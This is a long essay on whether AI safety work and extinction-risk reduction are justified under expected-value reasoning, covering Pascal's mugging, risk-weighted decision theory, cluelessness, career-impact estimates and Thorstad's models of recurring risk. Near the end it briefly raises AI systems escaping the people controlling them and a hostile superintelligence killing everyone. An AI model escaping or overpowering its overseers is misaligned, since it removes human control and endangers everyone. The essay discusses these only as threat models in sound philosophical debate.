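Ann could protect herself by looking ahead and refusing the first swap, or by making a plan and sticking to it. Kosonen considers ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that the money pump still makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible. I find the inconsistency more worrying than the lost dollars, because Ann's opinion of the same ticket depends on whether she considers it before or after the gate opens.

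### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) challenges expected-value maximization more broadly. On the standard theory, a 50% chance of a benefit always counts for half as much as the benefit. Buchak thinks a rational person may give it less weight because they care about how badly things could turn out as well as the average. In her *risk-weighted* theory, a person values a gamble by starting with the worst result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious person might square the chance, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it.

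Squaring the probability doesn't help someone who wants to refuse the mugger, though it seems to. It turns a chance of one in a billion into a weight of one in a quintillion, so the long shot needs a prize a quintillion times as good as the sure thing, instead of a billion times. Such a prize exists on an unbounded scale, so Beckstead and Thomas conclude that Buchak's theory is reckless unless it also has a ceiling on value.

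The theory does make a difference to the longtermist argument at ordinary probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill think that caution strengthens their case. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that caution can weaken it. A very long future full of misery would be worse than extinction, and preventing extinction makes that future possible as well as a good one.

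To illustrate the reversal with made-up numbers, suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a long, happy future, worth +1, and a 30% chance of an equally long, miserable one, worth −1. Extinction is worth 0.

- Expected value of survival: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4
- Risk-weighted value, squaring the chances: −1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02

An expected-value maximizer wants humanity to survive, but someone slightly more worried about bad outcomes would, on the same estimates, prefer extinction. If the chance of a miserable future were 10%, both would prefer survival, so the result depends on how likely we think such futures are. Pettigrew does not recommend ending the world. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's account of value or of moral duty, and he leaves open which conclusion to draw.

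### Not knowing the probabilities

All these arguments rely on probabilities that other philosophers doubt we have. This worry, called *cluelessness*, applies to modest bets as well as extreme ones.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of uncertainty about long-run effects from a troubling one. Helping someone across the road may hold up a few drivers, change which children they conceive that night, and so alter the rest of history. But we have no reason to expect those changes to be good rather than bad, so we can reasonably let them cancel out. The troubling form arises with interventions such as bednets. They prevent deaths, which affects how many children families have, population growth and economic development. We have specific reasons to think these effects will be good in the long run and specific reasons to think they will be bad, but we don't know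 how to weigh them, so assuming they cancel out would be a guess.

Some philosophers represent such ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness*, combines this with the rule that an option is permissible unless some other option does better on every probability in the range. Suppose the long-run effects of a $100 donation to bednets change humanity's chance of survival by something between minus one in a trillion and plus one in a trillion. With 10¹⁴ future people, the expected effect lies anywhere between a hundred lives lost and a hundred lives gained, a range far larger than the 0.025 lives that the nets save directly. Under Mogensen's rule, donating to bednets and donating to a charity that grants wishes to sick children are then both permissible. He concludes that we have no convincing decision theory that gives proper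 weight to the long term, reflects how deep our uncertainty is, and still supports effective altruists' usual priorities.

One could resist this by insisting that a rational person always has a single best estimate, however shaky. The rule then gives an answer again, but the answer may depend on whether that estimate is slightly above or below zero. The difficulty gets worse if the possibility of infinite value matters at all. Beckstead and Thomas note that for someone obsessed with infinity, an inconceivably small difference in probability will often determine what to do.

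Cluelessness counts against bednets as much as against work on extinction, so it gives us reason to prefer charities with quick results only if we also disregard the distant future. A longtermist might add that preventing extinction has a clearer long-run effect than almost anything else. That reply depends on the long-run future being good on balance, which Pettigrew's argument puts in doubt.

### How far the damage spreads

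The mugging is a problem for expected-value maximization only at extreme probabilities. A person who ignored every chance below one in two quadrillion would still agree with a maximizer about vaccines, seat belts and almost every real charity. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says he thinks formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that we can do without it in those cases, as people did for most of history. This is a reasonable way to live, but it gives no guidance on how large a value must be before the tool breaks.

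The St Petersburg gambles go further, because they show that an unbounded scale of value conflicts with principles that seem more certain than the rule of maximizing expected value. Anyone who wants to keep the rule must either set an upper limit on value or apply the rule only to gambles with a finite expected value. An upper limit affects choices well beyond the mugging, as the two bets on a coin show.

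Buchak's theory is a rival to expected-value maximization at every probability, including one half. If the risk aversion it allows is rational, expected-value maximization is at best one permissible rule among several, and someone can reject it without appealing to Pascal's mugging. The cluelessness objection is that we lack the numbers needed to apply the rule, not that the rule is wrong.

Defenders of longtermism often reply to the charge of fanaticism that the probabilities they deal with are not tiny. Whether that is true of AI safety is an empirical question. If it is true, they can answer Pascal's mugger, but they still need to respond to Pettigrew about miserable futures and to Greaves about effects that nobody can estimate.

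## Whether working on AI safety is a bet on a tiny probability

Critics who compare AI safety to Pascal's mugging usually mean that its supporters rely on an enormous payoff to offset a tiny chance of success. Bostrom's calculations lent themselves to this comparison. In 2015 a New Yorker profile repeated his claim about cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. That year, one effective altruist complained online that most arguments they heard for such work took this form.

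### The reply that p(doom) is high

Defenders of AI safety work usually answer that a catastrophe is fairly likely. When Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, compared AI risk to Pascal's mugging on his blog, a reader objected that many people put the chance of extinction from AI within a few decades at 5% or more. A 5% risk is worth worrying about even if the payoff from reducing it isn't huge. Cohen refused to retract the comparison.

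Ozy Brennan gives a longer version of this reply in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but nobody said one in a sextillion. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that someone has red hair, and people often reason about chances of that size. Brennan concludes that governments should regulate AI heavily.

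Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", has made similar replies for years. In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (2009), he objected to dismissing an argument because its stakes are high, when the problem with the wager is its low probability. He later regretted coining "Pascal's mugging" because people had started using it for any charitable appeal with high stakes. He also rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs to justify work on existential risk. He argues that if work on one danger has only a tiny chance of changing the world's fate, work on some other danger should have a larger chance.

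### The coin at the end of time

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that the critics and the defenders are both wrong. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think he has a one-in-a-bajillion chance of doing it, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people.

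Suppose a stranger says that giving him your wallet could save everyone from hell. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%. That high baseline risk should not persuade you to pay, because the probability that your paying makes the difference is still tiny. Thornley thinks this second probability determines whether you are being mugged. A defender of AI safety therefore has to show that the person deciding whether to act has a reasonable chance of averting the catastrophe.

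Thornley claims only that most people's chance of making a difference is much better than one in a bajillion. He says the situation is unsettled and his readers are at most about four social connections from the presidents and chief executives who will make the main decisions. This closeness is weak evidence, since people who want to speed AI up are just as close to them. It supports his claim, but it doesn't show whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

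A reader on LessWrong defended the old reply, saying that people who cite a high p(doom) are often discussing what governments should do and assume that a government could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough for the United States government. But he had mostly heard the reply used to reassure individuals who worried that they were wasting their careers, and for an individual the same assumption is much too doubtful to leave unstated.

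### Acting on one chance in a million

A small chance of making a difference can still be worth acting on. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would very probably come to no harm, but nobody regards the training as a case of Pascal's mugging.

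Voting works in a similar way. In an election with ten million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result might be between one in a million and one in ten million, depending on how close the race is. Suppose it is one in ten million, and a win for the better party would make each of ten million people $100 better off. The expected benefit of the vote to the public is then $100. With a hundred million people, the chance is ten times smaller and the total benefit ten times larger, so the expected benefit is still $100. A rule against acting on one-in-a-million chances would imply that nobody in a large country should vote.

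Robert Wiblin (2015), who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, used the same comparison in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*. He described someone who believes there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century, a 30% chance that the safety problem can be solved with more and earlier work, and that a team of five working for their whole careers would raise the chance of solving it by 0.3 percentage points. That gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% per member, about one in 17,000. Wiblin was happy for critics to call these numbers far too optimistic, as long as they argued about the numbers.

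Wiblin thought five people would add 20% to the effort at the time, which implies that about 25 people were already working on the problem. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. A commenter thought the 2025 estimate was too low because it left out dozens of organisations. If a new recruit's benefit depends on how much they add to the total effort, and the rest of Wiblin's example stays the same, each person's share is now about one in 700,000. Many people would now put the chance of superintelligence this century well above 10%, which would raise that share.

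AI safety differs from these everyday cases in two important ways. Voting takes an hour, while safety research can take a whole career, so someone might reasonably accept long odds for voting but not for research. Engineers also know how often engines fail, while AI safety researchers have no comparable record to work from. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that a brewery which also develops vaccines will lose its electricity unless someone buys him a £2 pint. Pascal puts the chance that his £2 would matter at one in a million. That is no smaller than a voter's chance of deciding an election, but Pascal has no record of similar events to base it on.

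The figures for AI safety fall somewhere between those for the engine and the brewery. Critics who call the work "Pascalian" sometimes mean only that people are making large decisions on numbers they cannot check. Brennan, who defends the field, describes a related trap called the *optimiser's curse*. If you compare many rough estimates and choose the option that looks best, you will tend to choose one whose value you have overestimated. That is a reason to lower the estimate for AI safety before comparing it with bednets, though nobody knows by how much.

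### One person's share

As an example with guessed numbers, suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety over their careers, together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and each deserve an equal share of the credit. Suppose also that we count only the eight billion people alive today.

- share of the cut in risk: 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million
- expected lives saved: 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000

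Each person might also make a catastrophe more likely. If the chance of that is 80% of the chance of preventing one, the expected number of lives saved falls to a fifth of what it was, or 1,600. Someone who gave $20,000 a year to bednets for forty years would save about 200 lives, at $4,000 each.

The one-point cut and the equal shares are the assumptions that matter most. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a 2023 forum post, estimates individual shares with several models, which its author calls extremely naive. In these models, an extra career averts between 10 and 49 microdooms, where a *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Each model assumes that the field can cut the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points, so it divides up a total that the author chose.

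The figure of 49 microdooms comes from a model that assumes 350 people in the field, with each recruit adding less than the one before. A logarithmic curve that reproduces this figure implies that those 350 people had already cut the risk by ten percentage points, which is hard to believe. With 1,100 people in the field, the same curve gives 16 microdooms.

Diminishing returns also mean that the newest recruit in the example adds less than the average share. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. Another of the microdoom models accounts for differences in ability, with a tenth of the workers doing 90% of the good and the median worker achieving about a ninth of the average.

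| Assumption (field of 10,000) | Chance of averting extinction | Expected lives saved | Less harm, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of a one-point cut | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Equal share of a 0.1-point cut | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 160 |
| Newest recruit to a one-point cut, logarithmic returns | 1 in 9 million | 870 | 170 |
| Median worker in a one-point cut | 1 in 9 million | 870 | 170 |

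All the shares are guesses. After allowing for harm, the last three rows come out slightly below the 200 lives that the bednet donor saves. So someone who thinks extinction is a serious risk, counts only people now alive, and ignores Pascalian worries about tiny probabilities can still have no clear reason to choose AI safety over earning money and giving it away. Someone with good evidence that they would be among the best tenth of researchers has a much stronger reason to choose it.

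### The chance of making things worse

The 80% figure is also made up, but the worry behind it is common. A commenter on Thornley's post observed that most people in the field seem to believe some respected safety work raises the risk, and to disagree only about which work. Thornley agreed that anyone considering a career in AI safety should count the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of averting one.

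Safety work could do harm in several ways. Researchers have reasons to speak well of their own field, and doing so may give governments and companies a false sense of security. They may also publish a dangerous idea to help their careers. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy discussed the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that worry about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI progress. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that faster progress was clearly bad, but he thought effective altruists had not given the possibility enough attention.

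*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* replies that, given the stakes, these harms would have to be very bad to outweigh the benefits. That is a mistake if the harm is a higher risk of the same catastrophe, because the stakes then multiply the harm as much as the benefit. The work has positive expected value only if the chance of raising the risk is smaller than the chance of lowering it, whether someone counts eight billion lives or 10²⁴. In the example, if the chance of raising the risk is 80% of the chance of lowering it, the work saves 1,600 expected lives. At 110%, 800 expected lives are lost.

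### What a threshold says to a person and to a field

Some philosophers avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below a threshold. In the example, such a rule can imply that one person should ignore AI safety but a government should fund it. Buffon's threshold was one in 10,000. His contemporary Condorcet set his at one in 144,768, according to a forum summary of a paper by Petra Kosonen. One person's chance of one in a million is below both, but the field's chance of one in a hundred is far above them. A team of seven just passes Condorcet's threshold, and an organisation of a hundred people just reaches Buffon's.

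The answers differ because small probabilities that are each rounded to zero can add up to one that isn't negligible. If a field of 10,000 people cuts the risk by a percentage point, but each person's share is treated as zero, the shares add up to zero. The same problem arises when one person takes a small risk repeatedly. Crossing a road without looking might carry a risk of injury of about eight in a million, which Buffon would let us ignore. Someone who did it every day for fifty years would have about a 13% chance of being hurt.

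Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that people whose individual efforts are each unlikely to succeed should consider what they could achieve together. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If everyone ignores small chances, nobody launches anything, even though launching all of them would almost certainly save the planet. She thinks work on existential risk is similar, and that the joint probability of success is large enough to count. Her example is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion could reduce the risk by one in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold for ignoring small probabilities but below Buffon's.

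A commenter on the forum summary of Kosonen's paper objected that a utilitarian chooses between the options they actually have, and what 9,999 other people do is not one of them. Two possible replies are that we should follow the rule that would work best if everyone followed it, and that my choice is evidence about what people like me will choose. The first did not persuade the commenter. They thought the second makes enough difference only if we count people like us across a vast multiverse, though they find it fairly likely that we live in one. The objection about other people's choices has force for a graduate choosing a career. It has very little for a foundation or a government that can pay for hundreds or thousands of posts at once, because the joint probability that those posts make a difference is the probability that its own decision does.

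The asteroid is also a more favourable case than AI, because the defences taken together will almost certainly succeed. Adding up the shares of the 10,000 safety workers in the example gets them past the threshold, but they still have a 99% chance of collectively making no difference.

A person might care about making a difference themselves and dislike taking risks with it. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) shows that this combination is hard to reconcile with benevolence. People who choose this way can all end up with a result that is worse by their own standards, and their choices can violate stochastic dominance.

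Thresholds also have odd implications for Thornley's stranger. Tail discounting, which Kosonen finds more plausible than ignoring every unlikely outcome, ignores only the improbable extremes. In Thornley's story, heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50%, so tail discounting ignores neither and still counts a one-in-a-bajillion shift between them. With ten bajillion people at stake, it implies that you should pay him. To justify refusing, you need a threshold on the difference you make, but that kind of threshold also implies that each of the 10,000 researchers should stay at home. Tail discounting does not imply this, because extinction, like heaven and hell, is likely enough to count.

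### Whether the tiny probability is the vast future

All these calculations count only people alive now. A reader of Brennan's post argued that critics of strong longtermism are concerned with a different small probability, that the future will contain septillions of people. The reader added that a high p(doom) lowers that probability further, because a civilisation that may well die this century is less likely to fill a galaxy.

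The tiny-probability objection is a good one against arguments that depend on 10²⁴ future people, but Kosonen finds that the case for AI safety can do without them. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion, while giving it to bednets saves 2.5 lives. AI safety therefore matches bednets if there are about 25 billion future lives. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of eighty years, that takes a few centuries, without space settlement or digital minds. The forum summary gives 265 years, though simple division gives about 180. Pandemic prevention beats bednets if humanity lasts a million years, the average lifespan of a human-like species, but asteroid detection does so only if humanity lasts closer to a billion.

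Hoping that humanity lasts a few more centuries is not Pascalian, though the calculation still relies on Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what a billion dollars would achieve. A high p(doom) does not by itself weaken the calculation much. If humanity has a one-in-six chance of dying out this century, as Ord estimates, the expected future shrinks by about a sixth. It shrinks far more if the risk stays that high in every later century, because humanity would then probably not last much longer even if it survived this one.

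## Mathematical models of the value of reducing extinction risk

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) calculates how much a high risk that recurs every century lowers the value of saving humanity in this century. It grants expected-value maximization and the impersonal view for the sake of argument. Many people in this debate believe both that the risk of extinction is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, and the paper challenges that combination.

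### When the risk never falls

The starting model comes from Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same probability of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

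At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Survival is worth this century's v plus the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. So

gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The gain does not depend on r, which cancels out. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Survival is worth 5v, so raising its probability by two percentage points gains 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same 10% reduction raises the probability of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v.

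In a comment on a summary of the paper by Harris, a reader objected that cutting the risk from 20% to 10% must do ten times as much good as cutting it from 2% to 1%. The larger cut does raise the chance of surviving this century by ten times as much. But in the riskier world, humanity would still face a 20% risk in each later century, so its expected future after surviving this one is a tenth as long, and the two cuts do equal good.

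Pessimism about the risk is an even weaker reason to reduce it if we compare equal absolute cuts. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. Ord made the same point earlier in *The Precipice*. The headline of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) is easy to misread. Reducing the risk is worth more if the optimists are right about it, but optimism does not itself lower the risk.

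Greaves and MacAskill's Earth-bound scenario has ten billion lives per century, and they guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If AI were the only danger, the gain would be 1% of a century's value, or 100 million lives at $10 each, which is 400 times better than bednets. If AI contributed only their 0.1 percentage points to a total risk of 20%, the same money would gain 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is twice as good as bednets. AI safety still beats bednets in the second case, but an ordinary disagreement about costs could reverse that result. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people now alive, and his argument does little to challenge such work.

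### Growth and lasting effects

A defender might reply that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad tries letting the value of a century grow in proportion to time, to its square, and to its cube. The cube roughly describes a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a fixed speed. A 10% relative cut in this century's risk then gains:

| Growth in value | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
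|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

If the value of each century grows over time, reducing extinction risk is worth more. The increase is far larger for people who expect low future risk than for those who expect high risk, because most of the added value lies in later centuries that a high-risk civilisation is unlikely to reach.

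Our actions might also lower the risk in later centuries. Thorstad shows that cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century gains v/r × f/(1 − f). If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Few people would claim that an institution founded today could achieve either cut.

### A time of perils

The assumption that does rescue the astronomical figures is the time of perils, the hypothesis that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the danger lasts only this century, at 20%, and the risk is 0.01% per century afterwards. Survival is now worth this century plus 9,999 more on average. The 10% cut still buys two percentage points of survival, so the gain is

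0.02 × (v + 9,999v) = 200v

This gain is two thousand times the earlier 0.1v, although the reduction in present risk is the same. The difference comes entirely from the lower risk assumed afterwards. In both calculations, the value of surviving is v divided by the *lasting* risk, so a higher estimate of lasting risk makes survival worth less. If the danger will soon pass, a higher estimate of this century's risk makes the same relative cut worth more. If this century's risk were 2% instead of 20%, that cut would gain only 20v.

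The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer or never falls so low. In this table the risk is 20% per century until the danger ends, and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
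| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Thorstad uses the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day to show that the value of reducing a risk depends on how long the danger lasts. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, the person should do everything they can to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should enjoy the days they have.

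He then asks why anyone should expect the risk to fall so far, since people who think it is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and there will be more of that later. He finds three arguments in the literature and rejects each.

Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop in extinction risk of several orders of magnitude. Unity among nations, for example, would help because a country that bears a small share of the loss has little reason to pay for prevention. But several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting with everyone else would multiply their stake by at most twenty.

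Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available. But in the model consumption causes the danger, while pessimists mostly fear technology such as AI and engineered viruses. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. The model also describes what an ideally managed society would do, whereas pessimists think real societies have badly neglected the problem.

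The last argument is that settling other planets would protect humanity. Settlements would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for the total risk. A hostile superintelligence or a determined group with a pathogen could probably also reach Mars.

The bottom row of the table requires a lasting risk of 0.01% per century, which is about as large as Ord's figure for natural risk alone. Human-made risk would have to disappear almost completely to reach it.

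### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), the published version of his 2023 paper, applies similar reasoning to other people's estimates.

The first alleged mistake is to count risk over the whole future (*cumulative* risk) instead of century by century. Bostrom does this when he calculates that cutting extinction risk by one in 100 million would save an expected 100 million lives. His scenario lasts ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the average risk must be below about two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than 20%. If the risk is 20% in every century and the cut applies only to this one, surviving this century is worth an expected five centuries of a billion lives each, so the cut saves an expected 50 lives or so. At a constant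 risk of 0.1%, it saves 10,000.

The second is to ignore *background* risk, the other dangers that remain after we reduce one of them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming ten billion people living for another million years. They used three estimates of the biological risk. With the middle one, Thorstad's corrections have this effect:

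| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20%, and only this century's biological risk falls | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Total risk of 1%, and only this century's biological risk falls | $1,800 to $5,000 |

His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life. The published figure is well below that, and the corrected figures are well above it. With the highest estimate of biological risk, the project still costs too much if total risk is 20%, at $250 to $1,000 per year of life, but it meets the benchmark if total risk is 1%.

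The correction for background risk matters less for AI if AI makes up a large part of total extinction risk. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20% risk. If the same $250 billion cut that half by 1% for this century only, each year of life saved would cost about $50, which passes the cost-effectiveness test. Background risk mainly weakens the case for working on small risks while large ones remain.

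The third alleged mistake is to assume that the human population will grow to fill whatever space is available. Many demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only twenty to thirty billion future births in total, before accounting for the risk of extinction. MacAskill illustrates the future with five million stick figures, each representing ten billion people, and the births in this projection would amount to only two or three of them.

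We can put these corrections into Greaves and MacAskill's own comparison, in which $100 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. With ten billion lives per century, the result depends on the lasting risk from everything else:

| Assumption about the future | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| Risk of 20% per century | 0.05 |
| Risk of 1% per century | 1 |
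| Risk of 0.1% per century | 10 |
| Risk of 0.01% per century | 100 |
| Thirty billion future births, no other risk | 0.03 |
| Bednets | 0.025 |

The 100 in the fourth row matches the figure Greaves and MacAskill reach with 10¹⁴ future people, so their most cautious scenario is equivalent to assuming a lasting risk of about 0.01% per century. Under the demographic projection, AI safety is almost exactly as cost-effective as bednets, since Kosonen's break-even point was about 25 billion future lives.

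Thorstad does not claim that his numbers are right. He concludes that if earlier calculations left out three important factors, they may have left out others too, and we could be as clueless about existential risk as Greaves thinks we are about bednets. He also argues that keeping risk low for a very long time requires cooperation between generations that can't bargain with one another. If this century's risk is 10% and humanity wants an average of one in a million, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

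### Ord's replies

Toby Ord replied on the EA Forum, beneath the abstract and introduction of Thorstad's paper. He thought the alleged mistakes were disagreements about modelling assumptions, and that Thorstad's own assumptions were more misleading than the ones he criticised.

Ord agrees that lasting a billion years requires a risk of roughly one in a billion per year. He points out that a living thing can have a risk that low, since the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has survived for about 500 million years. Bostrom's project requires only a small chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that the risk will fall to that level or lower for other reasons.

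That overstates the case for Bostrom's Earth-bound example. A one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ lives is 10¹⁰ expected lives, so reducing extinction risk by one in 100 million would be worth 100 lives, not 100 million. The reply works if the chance is much higher than one in a million, as Ord believes, or if the future could contain far more than 10¹⁶ lives.

Ord accepts that if background risk stayed high, the value of avoiding a near-term catastrophe would fall from "overwhelming" to "just large", but he thinks it more contentious to assume that risk will stay high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would last a million years, about the lifespan of a typical species. A one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would add more than a million years to the average. Another reader asked Ord why continued high risk was the contentious assumption, and suggested that this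 was the main point of disagreement. It seems to be, and Ord doesn't argue for his side in his comments.

Ord thinks the population that the Earth could support is a poor guide to how many people will live on it, but a better one than extrapolating today's birth rates over millions of years. Adding a scenario of permanent decline would improve the estimates without changing the average much. He suggests that his opponent could instead argue that the averages may be roughly correct but still get most of their value from very unlikely, very long futures, and that we might have Pascalian worries about using averages in such cases.

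### Does the danger pass?

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post presented as a broader critique of Thorstad, gives reasons to think that extinction risk will fall. It begins with the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years, which seems much too low.

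Some extinction risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, depend on how long we are exposed to them, while others are concentrated in a transition. If superintelligent AI is going to kill everyone, it will probably do so when people first build it, and the survivors of that period may not face the same risk again. Superintelligence might also be impossible, in which case the risk does not exist. Applying a 10% risk from AI to every century counts the same event repeatedly.

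Uncertainty about the extinction rate matters too. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1% per year is at least ten times too high. If we give equal credence to 0.1% and 0.01%, humanity has about an 18% chance of lasting ten thousand years. This is the average of the chances of survival at each rate, which are close to zero and 37%. Averaging the rates instead would give 0.055% per year and wrongly put the chance of survival at 0.4%. The further ahead we look, the more the lower rate dominates the average, because the higher rate leaves almost no chance of survival.

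The post also notes that a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive, and that the surviving population might last a very long time. Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction.

### Whether aligned AI would make humanity safe

Thorstad sets aside the argument that people in AI safety care about most, which is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He mentions it in a footnote and says that the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper. An earlier version of the work, *Existential risk pessimism* (Thorstad, 2022), claims only that arguments "which do not appeal to AI" are too weak.

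Larks, commenting on Harris's summary, objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, so Thorstad had attacked a straw man by leaving it out. Another commenter, titotal, thought one paper could not take on the whole debate. He credited Thorstad's with showing that the astronomical figures depend on the time of perils, which many people had not noticed. Larks answered that Thorstad rejects weaker arguments at length and then writes his conclusions as if the hypothesis had failed. That seems fair. Thorstad does show the dependence, but his conclusion about the actual value of reducing risk holds only if the AI argument for the time of perils also fails.

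The argument is that a superintelligent system that does what people intend could watch for dangerous weapons, design defences faster than attackers design attacks, and enforce agreements that governments now break. The protection might last as long as the system did. In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked what could possibly cause a 10% risk in every century for the rest of time. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything there is to invent, new technology no longer surprises it, and it can build defences against every danger it knows about. The exceptions would be threats with no defence, or none that anyone can afford. Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

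The critics doubted that protection could be so complete. titotal thought a risk near zero forever was wishful thinking, and calculated that an AI that permanently halved a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who works on AI, expected AI itself to remain the recurring danger, because the systems might escape in any century as long as they are much cleverer than the people controlling them.

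Another objection is that an AI powerful enough to stop anyone anywhere from building a weapon could also stop anyone from removing a government, and a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Still, a person who thinks AI could kill everyone already accepts much of what the argument depends on, which is that AI systems could become far more capable than humans. They can't easily dismiss a protective superintelligence as science fiction, but they can argue that destroying a civilisation is easier than guarding one, or that nobody will solve alignment. Someone who doubts that such systems are coming, as titotal does, loses the best argument for the time of perils but also has less reason to fear AI.

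### How much credence it takes

Reducing extinction risk can have a large expected value even if the danger probably won't pass. Suppose the risk either stays at 20% per century forever, in which case a 10% cut gains 0.1v, or falls to 0.01% per century after one dangerous century, in which case the cut gains 200v. If the second possibility has a 10% chance, the expected gain is about 20v. At 1% it is 2.1v, and at one in a thousand it is 0.3v. The safe future contributes half of the expected gain even when its probability is one in 2,000. Thorstad's low figure therefore requires near certainty that the risk will stay high, which his arguments against the time of perils don't aim to establish.

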